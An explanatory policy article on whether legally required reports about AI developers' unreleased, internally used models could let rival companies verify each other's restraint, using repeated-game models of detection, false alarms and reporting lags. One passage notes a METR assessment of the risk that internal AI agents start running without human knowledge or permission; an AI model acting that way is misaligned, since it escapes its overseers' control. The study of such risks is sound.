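# Reporting requirements on unreleased AI models as a way for rival developers to monitor each other

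## Unreleased models and why rivals cannot see whether a competitor is holding back

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, while outsiders have no access. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, normally use a new model internally for weeks or months before customers can, and they keep some models off the general market altogether. Recent laws in California and New York, and less clearly the European Union's AI Act, require developers to report on the risks of this internal use. Legislators were concerned with catastrophic accidents and misuse, but the reports could conceivably also let competing developers check whether their rivals are showing restraint. Whether they can depends on what the reports contain, who reads them and how soon.

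### How internal use differs from release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development, when staff are still building the model, and from external deployment, when customers or the public can use it. An internally deployed model already does useful work, but only for the company that made it.

An unreleased model often runs with fewer safeguards than a public one. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add content filters, but internally they often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, whereas an internal model may read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and start training runs, and employees with the right permissions can rewrite its instructions. The company can also use the model for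 its own research, including designing the next model.

For competition between developers, the most important use of an unreleased model is AI research. A model that does AI research helps its developer build the next model sooner, so a hidden lead can grow while it stays hidden. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's figure for one unreleased model, which staff reported made them four times as productive on average. The figure is self-reported, and output per employee is not the same as the speed of progress, but it suggests why a developer might prefer to keep such a model to itself. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, expect that companies may grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release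 would also help their competitors.

Researchers disagree about which models count as internally deployed. Charnock and colleagues define them by their tasks, counting any model that does research, generates training data or evaluates other models for its developer, even if customers can buy the same model. Delaney and colleagues include unreleased models and also in-house versions of public models that have extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. The definition matters because a developer could speed up its research with an unfiltered version of a product already on sale, which a rule limited to unreleased models would miss.

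### The gap between internal and public models in 2026

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It decided against general release because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws, and instead gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's own employees could still use the model, and according to the company's risk assessment, they used it heavily for coding, generating data and other work that the model carries out over many steps.

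In March 2026, the strongest Anthropic model that competitors could see was Opus 4.6. After 7 April, they could see that Anthropic was declining to sell its best model. That decision was cautious toward the public, but competitors could infer little from it about the pace of Anthropic's research, because a company can withhold a model from customers without slowing development at all.

Even after a release, the public product can be a poor guide to what the underlying model can do. In June 2026 Anthropic issued one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. Outsiders had access to both, so this was not internal deployment in the strict sense.

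Other developers also keep stronger or different models in-house. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the evaluation organisation METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This gave METR an unusually close view, but it did not publish a ranking and deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

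The usual gap between a model's first internal use and its public release is hard to establish, even in hindsight. Delaney and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. For GPT-5, they could find only that outside testers had the model for three weeks before release, and they note that OpenAI may have been using it for longer.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

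Several heads of AI companies have said they would go slower if their competitors did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic analysis, opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would stop too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

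By June, Anthropic had turned this preference into something closer to a conditional offer. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company's research institute expected Anthropic to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so, provided that systems existed to verify it. Those systems would also have to stop a bad actor from using the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret." The same week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

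The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. It said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A few days later, Willison (2026) put their number at 1,324. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

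In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan for pacing AI development. Pacing has come to mean developing no faster than safety work allows, as opposed to racing, or developing at full speed. Amodei explicitly says that pacing does not require a halt to training. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second requires the other companies to take part and, for some forms of coordination that Amodei called legally challenging, government support.

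Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was less impressed, pointing out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has an obvious commercial reason to favour a slowdown that preserves its lead. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Even so, given this commercial motive, a competitor would be unwise to treat the essay as evidence of what Anthropic is doing in its data centres.

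The accord that six AI firms signed with President Trump at the end of September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves." The autumn produced no enforceable agreement, so developers are left with tacit restraint, in which each holds back because it expects the others to respond if it does not.

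### Why tacit restraint needs information

Axios called the developers' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma," a term from game theory. Suppose two developers each decide, in a given period, whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (The numbers are arbitrary except for their order.) Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 3.

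Repeated play changes the incentives, because a developer's choice today can affect how its rival behaves later. A developer might follow a trigger strategy, holding back until a signal suggests that its rival has stopped doing so, then racing. In the harshest version, it races forever. A developer that breaks restraint against such a rival gains 1 in the first period but loses 2 in every later period, when it gets 1 instead of 3. If it gives enough weight to the future, it does better by holding back, even without a contract or court to enforce restraint.

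The threat of retaliation only works if the rival notices the breach. Until then, the racing developer keeps receiving 4. False alarms are also harmful, because a developer that wrongly concludes its rival is racing will start a race that neither wanted.

The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right model. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, which is not what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos. Fudenberg and Koh show that the game depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from continuing. When the risk is relatively low, each firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. When it is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too, so the firms face a coordination problem. In the example above, the high-risk case amounts to cutting the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. A developer then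 has no reason to race if its rival has stopped, but it will still race if it fears that its rival is racing, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0.

In the coordination problem, reports on internal models need only reassure developers who already want to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, they must expose breaches reliably enough to make them unprofitable, which is much harder. The public statements fit the coordination problem better, but developers can make such statements without meaning them, and a developer cannot observe how much risk its rival really sees. It therefore seems safer to judge the reporting rules by whether they would work in the prisoner's dilemma. Concealment does damage in either situation, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that pacing is harder to sustain when internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment.

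Game theorists also distinguish public signals from private information. A public signal, such as a product launch, is information about a developer's conduct that all rivals see and know the others see. Private information covers facts that only the developer, or only a regulator, knows, such as the test scores of an unreleased model or the share of computing power that goes to internal research. These facts stay private from competitors even if the developer reports them to a state agency in confidence.

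Rivals need to know what the others have seen. If one of three developers learns through a private channel that a second has begun to race, and races in response, the third sees only that the first has abandoned restraint and may retaliate against the wrong company. A public signal lets all three tell a breach from a response to one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing the July statement, saying it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

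Public information about a developer's models comes almost entirely from releases. Kwon and Casper list market entry, user reports, independent research, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny as sources of information about released models. They find no equivalent for internal models, about which outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Rivals therefore cannot tell whether a developer that has released nothing for four months has slowed down or is using a much stronger model to build the next one. Voluntary disclosure does not solve this problem, because a company that was quietly racing would have the least reason to disclose anything.

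### What a report must do to work as monitoring

Mandatory reports could fill this gap if they had four properties. First, they must be informative, meaning that a developer that is racing would have to file a noticeably different report from one that is holding back. A description of safeguards might read the same in both cases. Rivals would probably learn more from the share of computing power devoted to internal models, or from how long those models work without human direction. Delaney and colleagues think detailed reporting on the automation of AI research could be a leading indicator of accelerating capabilities.

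Reports must also be prompt. The observation lag, the time between a change in a developer's internal conduct and rivals learning of it, determines how long a developer can benefit from a breach before anyone responds. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. If Anthropic had been filing quarterly reports, and had filed one just before that use began on 24 February, the next would have arrived about seven weeks after the announcement.

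Reports must also be visible to rivals. An accurate and timely report that stays in a regulator's files may help the regulator prevent an accident, but rivals cannot use a trigger strategy in response to a report they don't see, and a developer thinking of breaking restraint knows this.

Finally, rivals have little reason to believe a developer's unaudited account of its own restraint. Outside assessment helps, but METR acknowledged limits in its own exercise. Companies could withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the use of their non-public information, and they could redact that information. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's models, data or staff, and calls them the "key step" for verifying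 any commitment to pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported in November that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. They can reassure OpenAI or Google about Anthropic's conduct, but they don't show Anthropic what OpenAI or Google is doing.

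## How imperfect reports can sustain restraint

Even a well-designed reporting rule will miss some breaches of restraint and make some compliant developers look suspicious. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly to explain how cartel members keep prices high when any of them could secretly undercut the others. Their models show how reliable a signal must be to sustain restraint between rivals.

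### The condition for restraint

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma between two developers, a developer's payoff is T if it races alone, R if both hold back and P if both race. Neither sees the other's choice, but after each period both see whether a public alarm has sounded, perhaps because a published report showed an unexpected jump in the computing power used for internal research. The detection probability, q, is the chance per period that a breach sets off an alarm. The false-alarm probability, p, is the chance per period that an alarm sounds although both held back. Both developers follow the harshest trigger strategy, which is to race permanently after the first alarm.

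The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a developer gives to the next period relative to this one. Racing forever is therefore worth P + δP + δ²P and so on, which adds up to P/(1−δ). Call the value of continued restraint V. A developer that holds back gets R now, and then faces a 1−p chance of further restraint and a p chance of a permanent race:

V = R + δ[(1−p)V + pP/(1−δ)]

An alarm costs the developer the difference between V and P/(1−δ). Call this loss L. Subtracting P/(1−δ) from both sides gives

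L = (R−P) + δ(1−p)L, so L = (R−P) / [1 − δ(1−p)]

A developer that breaks restraint for one period gains T−R immediately, but raises the chance of an alarm from p to q. Restraint holds if this gain is no larger than the expected loss, which arrives one period later:

T−R ≤ δ(q−p)L

Substituting for L and solving for δ gives the condition:

δ ≥ (T−R) / [(T−R)(1−p) + (q−p)(R−P)]

It is enough to check a single breach, because a developer that cannot profit from one cannot profit from a series of them either.

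Now let T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. These are the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, except that the lone racer gets 5 instead of 4, which doubles the immediate gain from a breach. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1+q−2p).

| Detection probability (q) | False-alarm probability (p) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | None below 1 |

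If every breach sets off an alarm, restraint can hold as long as each developer values the next period at least half as much as the present one. If the alarm misses three breaches in four, restraint can still hold, but developers must value the next period more. False alarms do more damage than missed breaches. In this example, a one-point rise in the percentage of false alarms cancels out a two-point rise in the percentage of breaches detected.

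The last case fails for any developer that discounts the future at all. A breach raises the chance of an alarm by only 0.1, so an alarm would have to reduce a developer's payoff by 20 to deter a gain of 2. Honest developers would suffer that loss in one period out of ten, or 2 per period on average, which would cut their payoff from 3 to 1. Racing all the time would also give them 1, so the threat of a return to racing would not deter a breach. In general, restraint requires q/p to exceed (T−P)/(R−P), which is 2 here. But the result depends on the payoffs. With T back at 4, the same alarm sustains restraint once δ reaches 0.91.

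*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of the condition for any number of players, assuming no false alarms. A trigger arrangement holds if and only if (1−δ)G ≤ δψv for every player, where G is the gain from being the only one to break restraint, ψ is the detection probability, and v is the advantage of universal restraint over universal racing. With two identical developers, this is the condition above with p set to zero.

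The inequality must hold for every developer, so restraint depends on the one that is most tempted or worst monitored. With δ at 0.9 and no false alarms, a developer with the payoffs in the example holds back if detection is at least 11% likely. For a developer that would get 7 by racing alone, detection must be at least 22% likely. Dasdan also shows that when this arrangement fails, no other arrangement based on public information can sustain permanent full restraint, unless the other developers can push a defector's payoff below what it would get if everyone raced. Dasdan suspects that the inequality fails for at least one AI developer where obstacles to enforcement are severe, but calls this a hypothesis because nobody has measured δ or the detection probabilities.

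### Punishment when nobody has cheated

If developers respond to any alarm by racing permanently, a false alarm will eventually start a race. With a false-alarm probability of p = 0.1 per period, restraint lasts ten periods on average. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a temporary punishment instead. Firms in the model see only the market price, not one another's output. The price falls when a firm secretly overproduces, but also when demand is weak. When it drops below an agreed trigger, all the firms compete normally for a fixed time and then go back to colluding.

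In this model no firm ever cheats, but price wars still happen. The firms can work out that a low price reflects weak demand, because they know that none of them had a reason to overproduce. They still carry out the punishment, because without it cheating would be profitable. Once a firm expects the others to compete, it does best by competing too. Green and Porter illustrate this with a hypothetical industry that receives weekly price data and has price wars lasting ten weeks. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, a price war breaks out about once a year. They chose figures close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, an industry they think fits the model well.

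Temporary punishment also helps in the two-developer example. With q = 0.5, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, false alarms reduce the average discounted payoff from 3 to about 2.05 if the first alarm ends restraint for good. Racing for only five periods after each alarm, the shortest punishment that deters a breach, raises the payoff to 2.46. No length of punishment can sustain restraint when q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, because a shorter race reduces honest developers' losses from false alarms but also weakens deterrence.

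A brief return to racing would therefore not necessarily prove that tacit restraint had failed, or that anyone had broken it. But the companies have to carry out this punishment even when they all believe the alarm was false. Their heads would be tempted to call each other and agree to ignore it, and if they expected to do that every time, the alarm would not deter anyone.

Green and Porter also note that a cartel does best by giving up some profit in normal periods, so that it needs fewer and shorter price wars. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a milder slowdown than they would choose if they could trust each other completely. It would achieve less, but they would have less to gain from breaking it.

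### What makes a public signal informative

A reporting rule that catches more breaches can be worse at sustaining restraint. For example, an alarm with q = 0.6 and p = 0.3 catches more breaches than one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.1, but it cannot sustain restraint at any δ below 1, because its detection probability is only twice its false-alarm probability. The more sensitive alarm is a degraded version of the other, since anyone could reproduce it by ignoring 2.5% of the other alarm's warnings and sounding a warning at random in 22.5% of its quiet periods.

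In the statistician David Blackwell's ranking of signals, one signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that players can sustain a larger set of payoffs when a signal improves in this sense. Intuitively, players with a better signal can always add the noise back and behave as they did before, so they can still sustain every outcome they could before. The theorem applies to public signals in a game that stays the same from period to period, and better information can hurt when those conditions fail.

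The theorem does not rank every pair of rules, such as vague quarterly reports against thorough but occasional audits. Kim and Obara (2025), in *Asymptotic value of monitoring structures in stochastic games*, find that very patient players can do at least as well with the rarer but more accurate signal, because they can disregard the periods without one. Suppose that an infallible audit takes place at random in one period out of ten, so that q = 0.1 and p = 0. In the two-developer example, sustaining restraint with this audit requires a δ of 0.91, against 0.77 for the alarm with q = 0.5 and p = 0.1. Developers that patient get the full payoff of 3 with the audit, since it never triggers a race by mistake. With the alarm, they cannot average more than 2.5 if they always punish each other together. The alarm is better for less patient developers, with a δ between 0.77 and 0.91, because the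 audit cannot sustain restraint in that range.

Joint punishment is wasteful because it also hurts players who complied. Green and Porter's firms have no alternative, since a low market price does not reveal who overproduced. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) covers cases where the public signal, though noisy, helps identify which player deviated. It proves that sufficiently patient players can then sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it, a type of result game theorists call a folk theorem. The central condition is that a deviation by one player must never produce the same pattern of signals as a deviation by another.

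*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies this theorem to a problem similar to AI reporting. The firms in its model have agreed to tell each other about security breaches, but each would rather not disclose its own. An outside monitor publishes a fallible judgement on each firm's honesty. When the monitor judges one of two firms dishonest, that firm's future payoff falls and the other's rises, so their combined payoff stays high.

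Naghizadeh and Liu's result requires the monitor to be more likely to accuse a firm that conceals than one that discloses, but the gap can be small. Even the alarm with q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, which was useless under joint punishment, could sustain restraint between very patient developers if each had its own alarm. It is unclear how patient they would have to be, because Naghizadeh and Liu left the effect of accuracy on the required discount factor for future work.

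This is an argument for reports that identify the company. An industry total would resemble Green and Porter's market price, whereas separate company reports could support separate punishments. But in the two-developer game, punishing only the suspect would mean the suspect kept holding back while its rival raced for a while. The suspect would have to accept falling behind to restore cooperation, even though it might well be innocent. It's hard to imagine a leading AI company doing this without an explicit agreement.

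### When each developer has its own evidence

Private evidence, such as a new recruit's account of a competitor's research, can leave developers with different suspicions. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) studies this problem using the example of secret price cutting, where a firm cannot see its rivals' prices and has to guess them from its own sales. A firm with poor sales may suspect cheating when the others see no reason to. The paper shows that cooperation can survive if the firms tell each other what they have observed, which in effect makes their private signals public.

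The firms also need a reason to tell the truth. In the construction that Naghizadeh and Liu borrow from Kandori and Matsushima, a player's report affects the others' payoffs but never its own, so the player gains nothing by lying. This requires at least three players. In *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Compte (1998) points out that a player may also keep quiet about a suspected breach because the resulting sanction would hurt it too. A developer that expects an accusation to start a race would have this reason to stay silent. With three or more players, a breach may be detected even if some of them stay silent. Compte also finds that players can lose less in deterring breaches by collecting observations for a while before revealing them, although this delays sanctions.

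Mandatory public reports would spare developers some of this, since all of them would read the same document. But each developer would be reporting on itself, and its report would affect how its rivals treat it. None of these models has that problem, because the signal comes from a market or an independent monitor in the public-signal models, and players report on one another in the private-signal models. Developers therefore couldn't rely on the device in Kandori and Matsushima's model that ensures players lose nothing by reporting honestly. If a racing developer can write the same report as one that is holding back, q falls to p and the public alarm becomes useless.

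### Detection in a model of the AI race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model AI development as a race of many rounds. Safe developers pay a cost of 1 in each round. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and, in the standard version, move 1.5 times as fast. The developers share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that is always unsafe risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It may also be found out in any round and earn nothing for that round. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies have done well.

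When the finish is near, the prize is so much larger than the income from each round that the chance of being found out doesn't affect the result. Both developers would be better off if both were safe whenever the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but safe strategies win out only when it exceeds 78%. Between those two levels, developers drift into unsafe conduct that leaves them worse off. When the finish is far away, detection matters a great deal. At the standard values, if unsafe conduct is never detected, a developer that is always safe does better against unsafe ones only when the risk of a setback is above 64%. If unsafe developers are found out half the time, the safe developer does better even with no risk of a setback.

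The result for short races depends on the assumption that a developer who is found out loses its income for the round but keeps its chance at the prize. Under that assumption, a larger prize makes detection less important. Han and colleagues also tried penalties that lasted several rounds, but the result did not change because the prize was still safe. An alarm that led a regulator to block the winning model would have a different effect. The model also does not test whether rivals can monitor each other. One of its strategies copies the opponent's previous move, much like a trigger strategy, but the developer sees that move perfectly. The model does suggest that alarms and retaliation lose their deterrent effect near the end of a race unless they threaten the final prize.

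### Where the assumptions fit AI developers badly

All the theorems on public and private monitoring assume that the players expect to meet again many times. A decisive lead, meaning one that rivals could never close, would end the game. Suppose that a developer gives the next period a weight of 0.95, but thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will have won by then, whatever it does. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, just below the 0.77 needed to sustain restraint under the alarm with q = 0.5 and p = 0.1. The problem is worse if a breach could produce the decisive lead, because T would then be far larger than 5. If both developers knew which period would be the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in that period, or therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the present.

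Green and Porter assume a stable industry, where firms can learn what price is normal. AI developers have no such baseline. The computing power that would have revealed a breach one year may be routine the next, so p and q will drift, and the temptation to race alone probably grows as models become better at AI research. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, show that players can sometimes cooperate without knowing the payoffs or how signals relate to conduct, provided that the signals meet certain conditions for telling the possibilities apart. But in their model, the underlying payoffs and signal structure stay fixed. According to Kim and Obara, when the situation changes from period to period, a more informative signal no longer guarantees a larger set of sustainable outcomes at a given level of patience.

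The example also has only two developers. If five companies each had a 2% chance of a false alarm per period, and any alarm set off a general race, the chance of a race would be almost 10% per period. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, moving from two teams to five raises the setback risk at which safe strategies win out from 78% to 94%, because it becomes more likely that at least one team is unsafe and finishes first. Compte's result indicates that having more developers would help when evidence is private, but this advantage seems small compared with the extra false alarms and the greater chance that one company gives in to temptation.

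The alarm in the example sounds immediately after the breach, but reports on internal models would arrive late. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the folk theorem to information that arrives after a random delay.

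## How long a model can stay hidden before restraint fails

That theorem applies to players patient enough to wait out the delay. It does not establish whether developers can hide a model for a week or a year before their rivals lose the reason to hold back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, answers this question for two competing AI firms. The delay they can tolerate depends heavily on how dangerous it is to race.

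### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or of public institutions' preparations, rises at a constant speed g, where g is between 0 and 1. A firm that has reached the threshold is pacing when it develops at speed g.

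There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disaster arrives. If λ is constant at 0.7, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 50%. The hazard can also grow as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold. After a pause, existing models stay risky until safety catches up with them.

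Until a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress therefore raises profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Development itself costs nothing, so a firm slows down only because of the disaster risk or its rival's likely response. The firms also ignore any harm to the rest of society. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if they took it into account.

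### When firms want restraint at all

Suppose first that each firm sees the other's capability immediately and that both start at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α−β) with no risk of disaster. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α−β, but a disaster may end those profits. Racing adds (1−g)(α−β) to the growth rate, so if the hazard rate of disaster is a constant λ, both firms prefer racing whenever λ is less than (1−g)(α−β).

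When the risk is this low, no equilibrium keeps the firms pacing forever. By racing, either one does at least as well as it would if both raced, whatever the other does. Neither firm wants the restraint that an outsider might want from them, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma.

A firm that races while its rival continues to pace gains more than it would if both raced, because the rival's progress does not reduce its profits any faster. Its growth rate rises by (1−g)α. When λ lies between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each would rather race alone if the other never responded. The firms then face the prisoner's dilemma described in the earlier sections, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing and racing are both equilibria.

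When the hazard exceeds (1−g)α, it outweighs even the gain from racing alone. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not, because a firm with a lead would do better to stay at the threshold for a while, safe from disaster, and let its rival close part of the gap. If the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard," the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the varying one does.

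In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and the leader decides when to stop and let this happen. The leader gives up its lead, so this kind of slowdown doesn't fit well with Karpf's suspicion that a company in front would use pacing to stay there. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical illustrations, a leader whose rival will keep racing after drawing level gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit from waiting and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it will wait only if it expects the rival to stop.

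### The critical lag

In the second version of the model, firms cannot see each other's internal work. A new AI model stays hidden for a fixed deployment lag, L, and produces neither profit nor risk until its release. Without reports, rivals learn of it only at release, so the observation lag is also L.

Suppose that one firm secretly starts to race. For a time L, its rival sees only the releases that it would have seen anyway, and goes on pacing. Then the rival discovers the breach and races forever. But neither firm can develop faster than speed 1, so the rival never makes up the ground it lost, and the firm that raced first keeps a lead of (1−g)L. Measured against its profits at the start, the breach is worth

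B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r−α+βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1−g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r−α+β)s − Λ(s)) ds

where Λ(s) is the hazard that has accumulated after racing for a time s. The first integral covers the period in which the rival is still pacing. The second covers the open race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the lasting benefit of the lead.

Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α−β)). A breach is worth B(L), which rises with the lag L because a longer lag gives the firm a bigger lead. At intermediate risk, there is a single critical lag, L*, at which a breach and pacing are worth the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms can sustain pacing if and only if L is no longer than L*.

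Outside the intermediate range of risk, the lag makes no difference. At low risk, the firms cannot sustain pacing even if each sees the other's models almost at once. A reporting law would show each firm that the other was racing, and both would keep racing. At high risk, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out.

Prompt information makes restraint possible at intermediate risk but doesn't guarantee it, because racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk when the firms start out even. If its rival is going to race anyway, a firm that slows down loses profit without reducing the risk of disaster. Restraint therefore also requires each firm to expect it from the other.

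The threat to race after a breach is at least credible. When risk is intermediate, racing is a firm's best response to a breach whatever it believes about its rival's hidden models, so carrying out the threat is in its own interest.

### A worked example

One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. With these values and a constant hazard, the intermediate range runs from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1, and pacing forever is worth 0.4. The value of a secret race becomes

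B(L) = 1/(1.5+λ) − 0.5e^(−(1.5+λ)L) / [(1.5+λ)(2+λ)]

Setting this equal to 0.4 and solving for L gives

L* = −ln[0.8(2+λ)(1−λ)] / (1.5+λ)

| Hazard (λ) | Value of racing together | Value of racing alone, never detected | Critical lag (L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.53 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | No limit |

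At λ = 0.7, a secret race that the rival discovers after 0.1 units of time is worth 0.39, slightly less than pacing. If discovery takes 0.3 units, the race is worth 0.41 and restraint fails. The advantage gained is small. If discovery takes 0.2 units, the firm gains a lead of only 0.1 units of capability, which keeps its profits about 10% higher than in a level race. This is enough to make up for the disaster risk because the lead is permanent.

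The critical lag grows sevenfold as the hazard λ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and it increases without limit as λ approaches 1. Both firms in the model face the same hazard and know it. If real developers disagreed about the danger, the one that saw the least would presumably be the first to abandon restraint, and a developer that put λ at 0.4 would race no matter how quickly its rivals could find out.

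Faster safety work can substitute for faster reports. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, so a hazard of 0.6, which previously supported pacing only at lags up to 0.09, now supports it at any lag. Greater patience also allows longer lags. If r falls from 3 to 1.2, the critical lag at λ = 0.7 rises from 0.20 to 0.65.

All of this assumes that the released models start at the safety threshold. If they are already well above it, the firms may lose too much by pausing. With λ = 0.7 and immediate observation, two evenly matched firms above the threshold will stop only if safety can catch up within 0.07 units of time. If the leading developers passed the threshold some time ago, there is therefore less reason for hope than the table suggests.

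The time units are not calibrated, so a critical lag of 0.20 has no fixed length in days. One way to convert lags to days is to assume how long profits take to multiply by about 2.7, which they do in one unit of time when both firms race. If that took a year, the critical lags at hazards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 would be 32, 72 and 222 days. If it took three months, they would be 8, 18 and 56 days.

The other numbers are unrealistic under either calendar. If one unit of time is a year, even the lowest hazard that allows pacing implies a 39% chance of disaster in the first year above the threshold, and a discount rate of 3 means that the firms give profits a year away only 5% of the weight of profits today. The risk has to be this high for pacing to work partly because the firms count only their own lost profits. The results in days are useful for comparing reporting rules, but they don't estimate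 how long a real developer could safely keep a model hidden.

### From release dates to reporting dates

Fudenberg and Koh note that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator. A more exact version of this claim can be inferred from their model, but it is not one of their results.

Suppose a law reveals each firm's internal capability to its rival after a time l, which is shorter than L. The firms still release their models after L, so a change in development speed takes that long to affect profits or risk. But this delay shifts later profits equally whether a firm races or paces, so it cancels out of the comparison in Fudenberg and Koh's proof. The lag matters only because it determines when the rival starts to respond, which with reports is after l instead of L. A secret race is then worth B(l), and at intermediate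 risk pacing is sustainable if and only if l ≤ L*.

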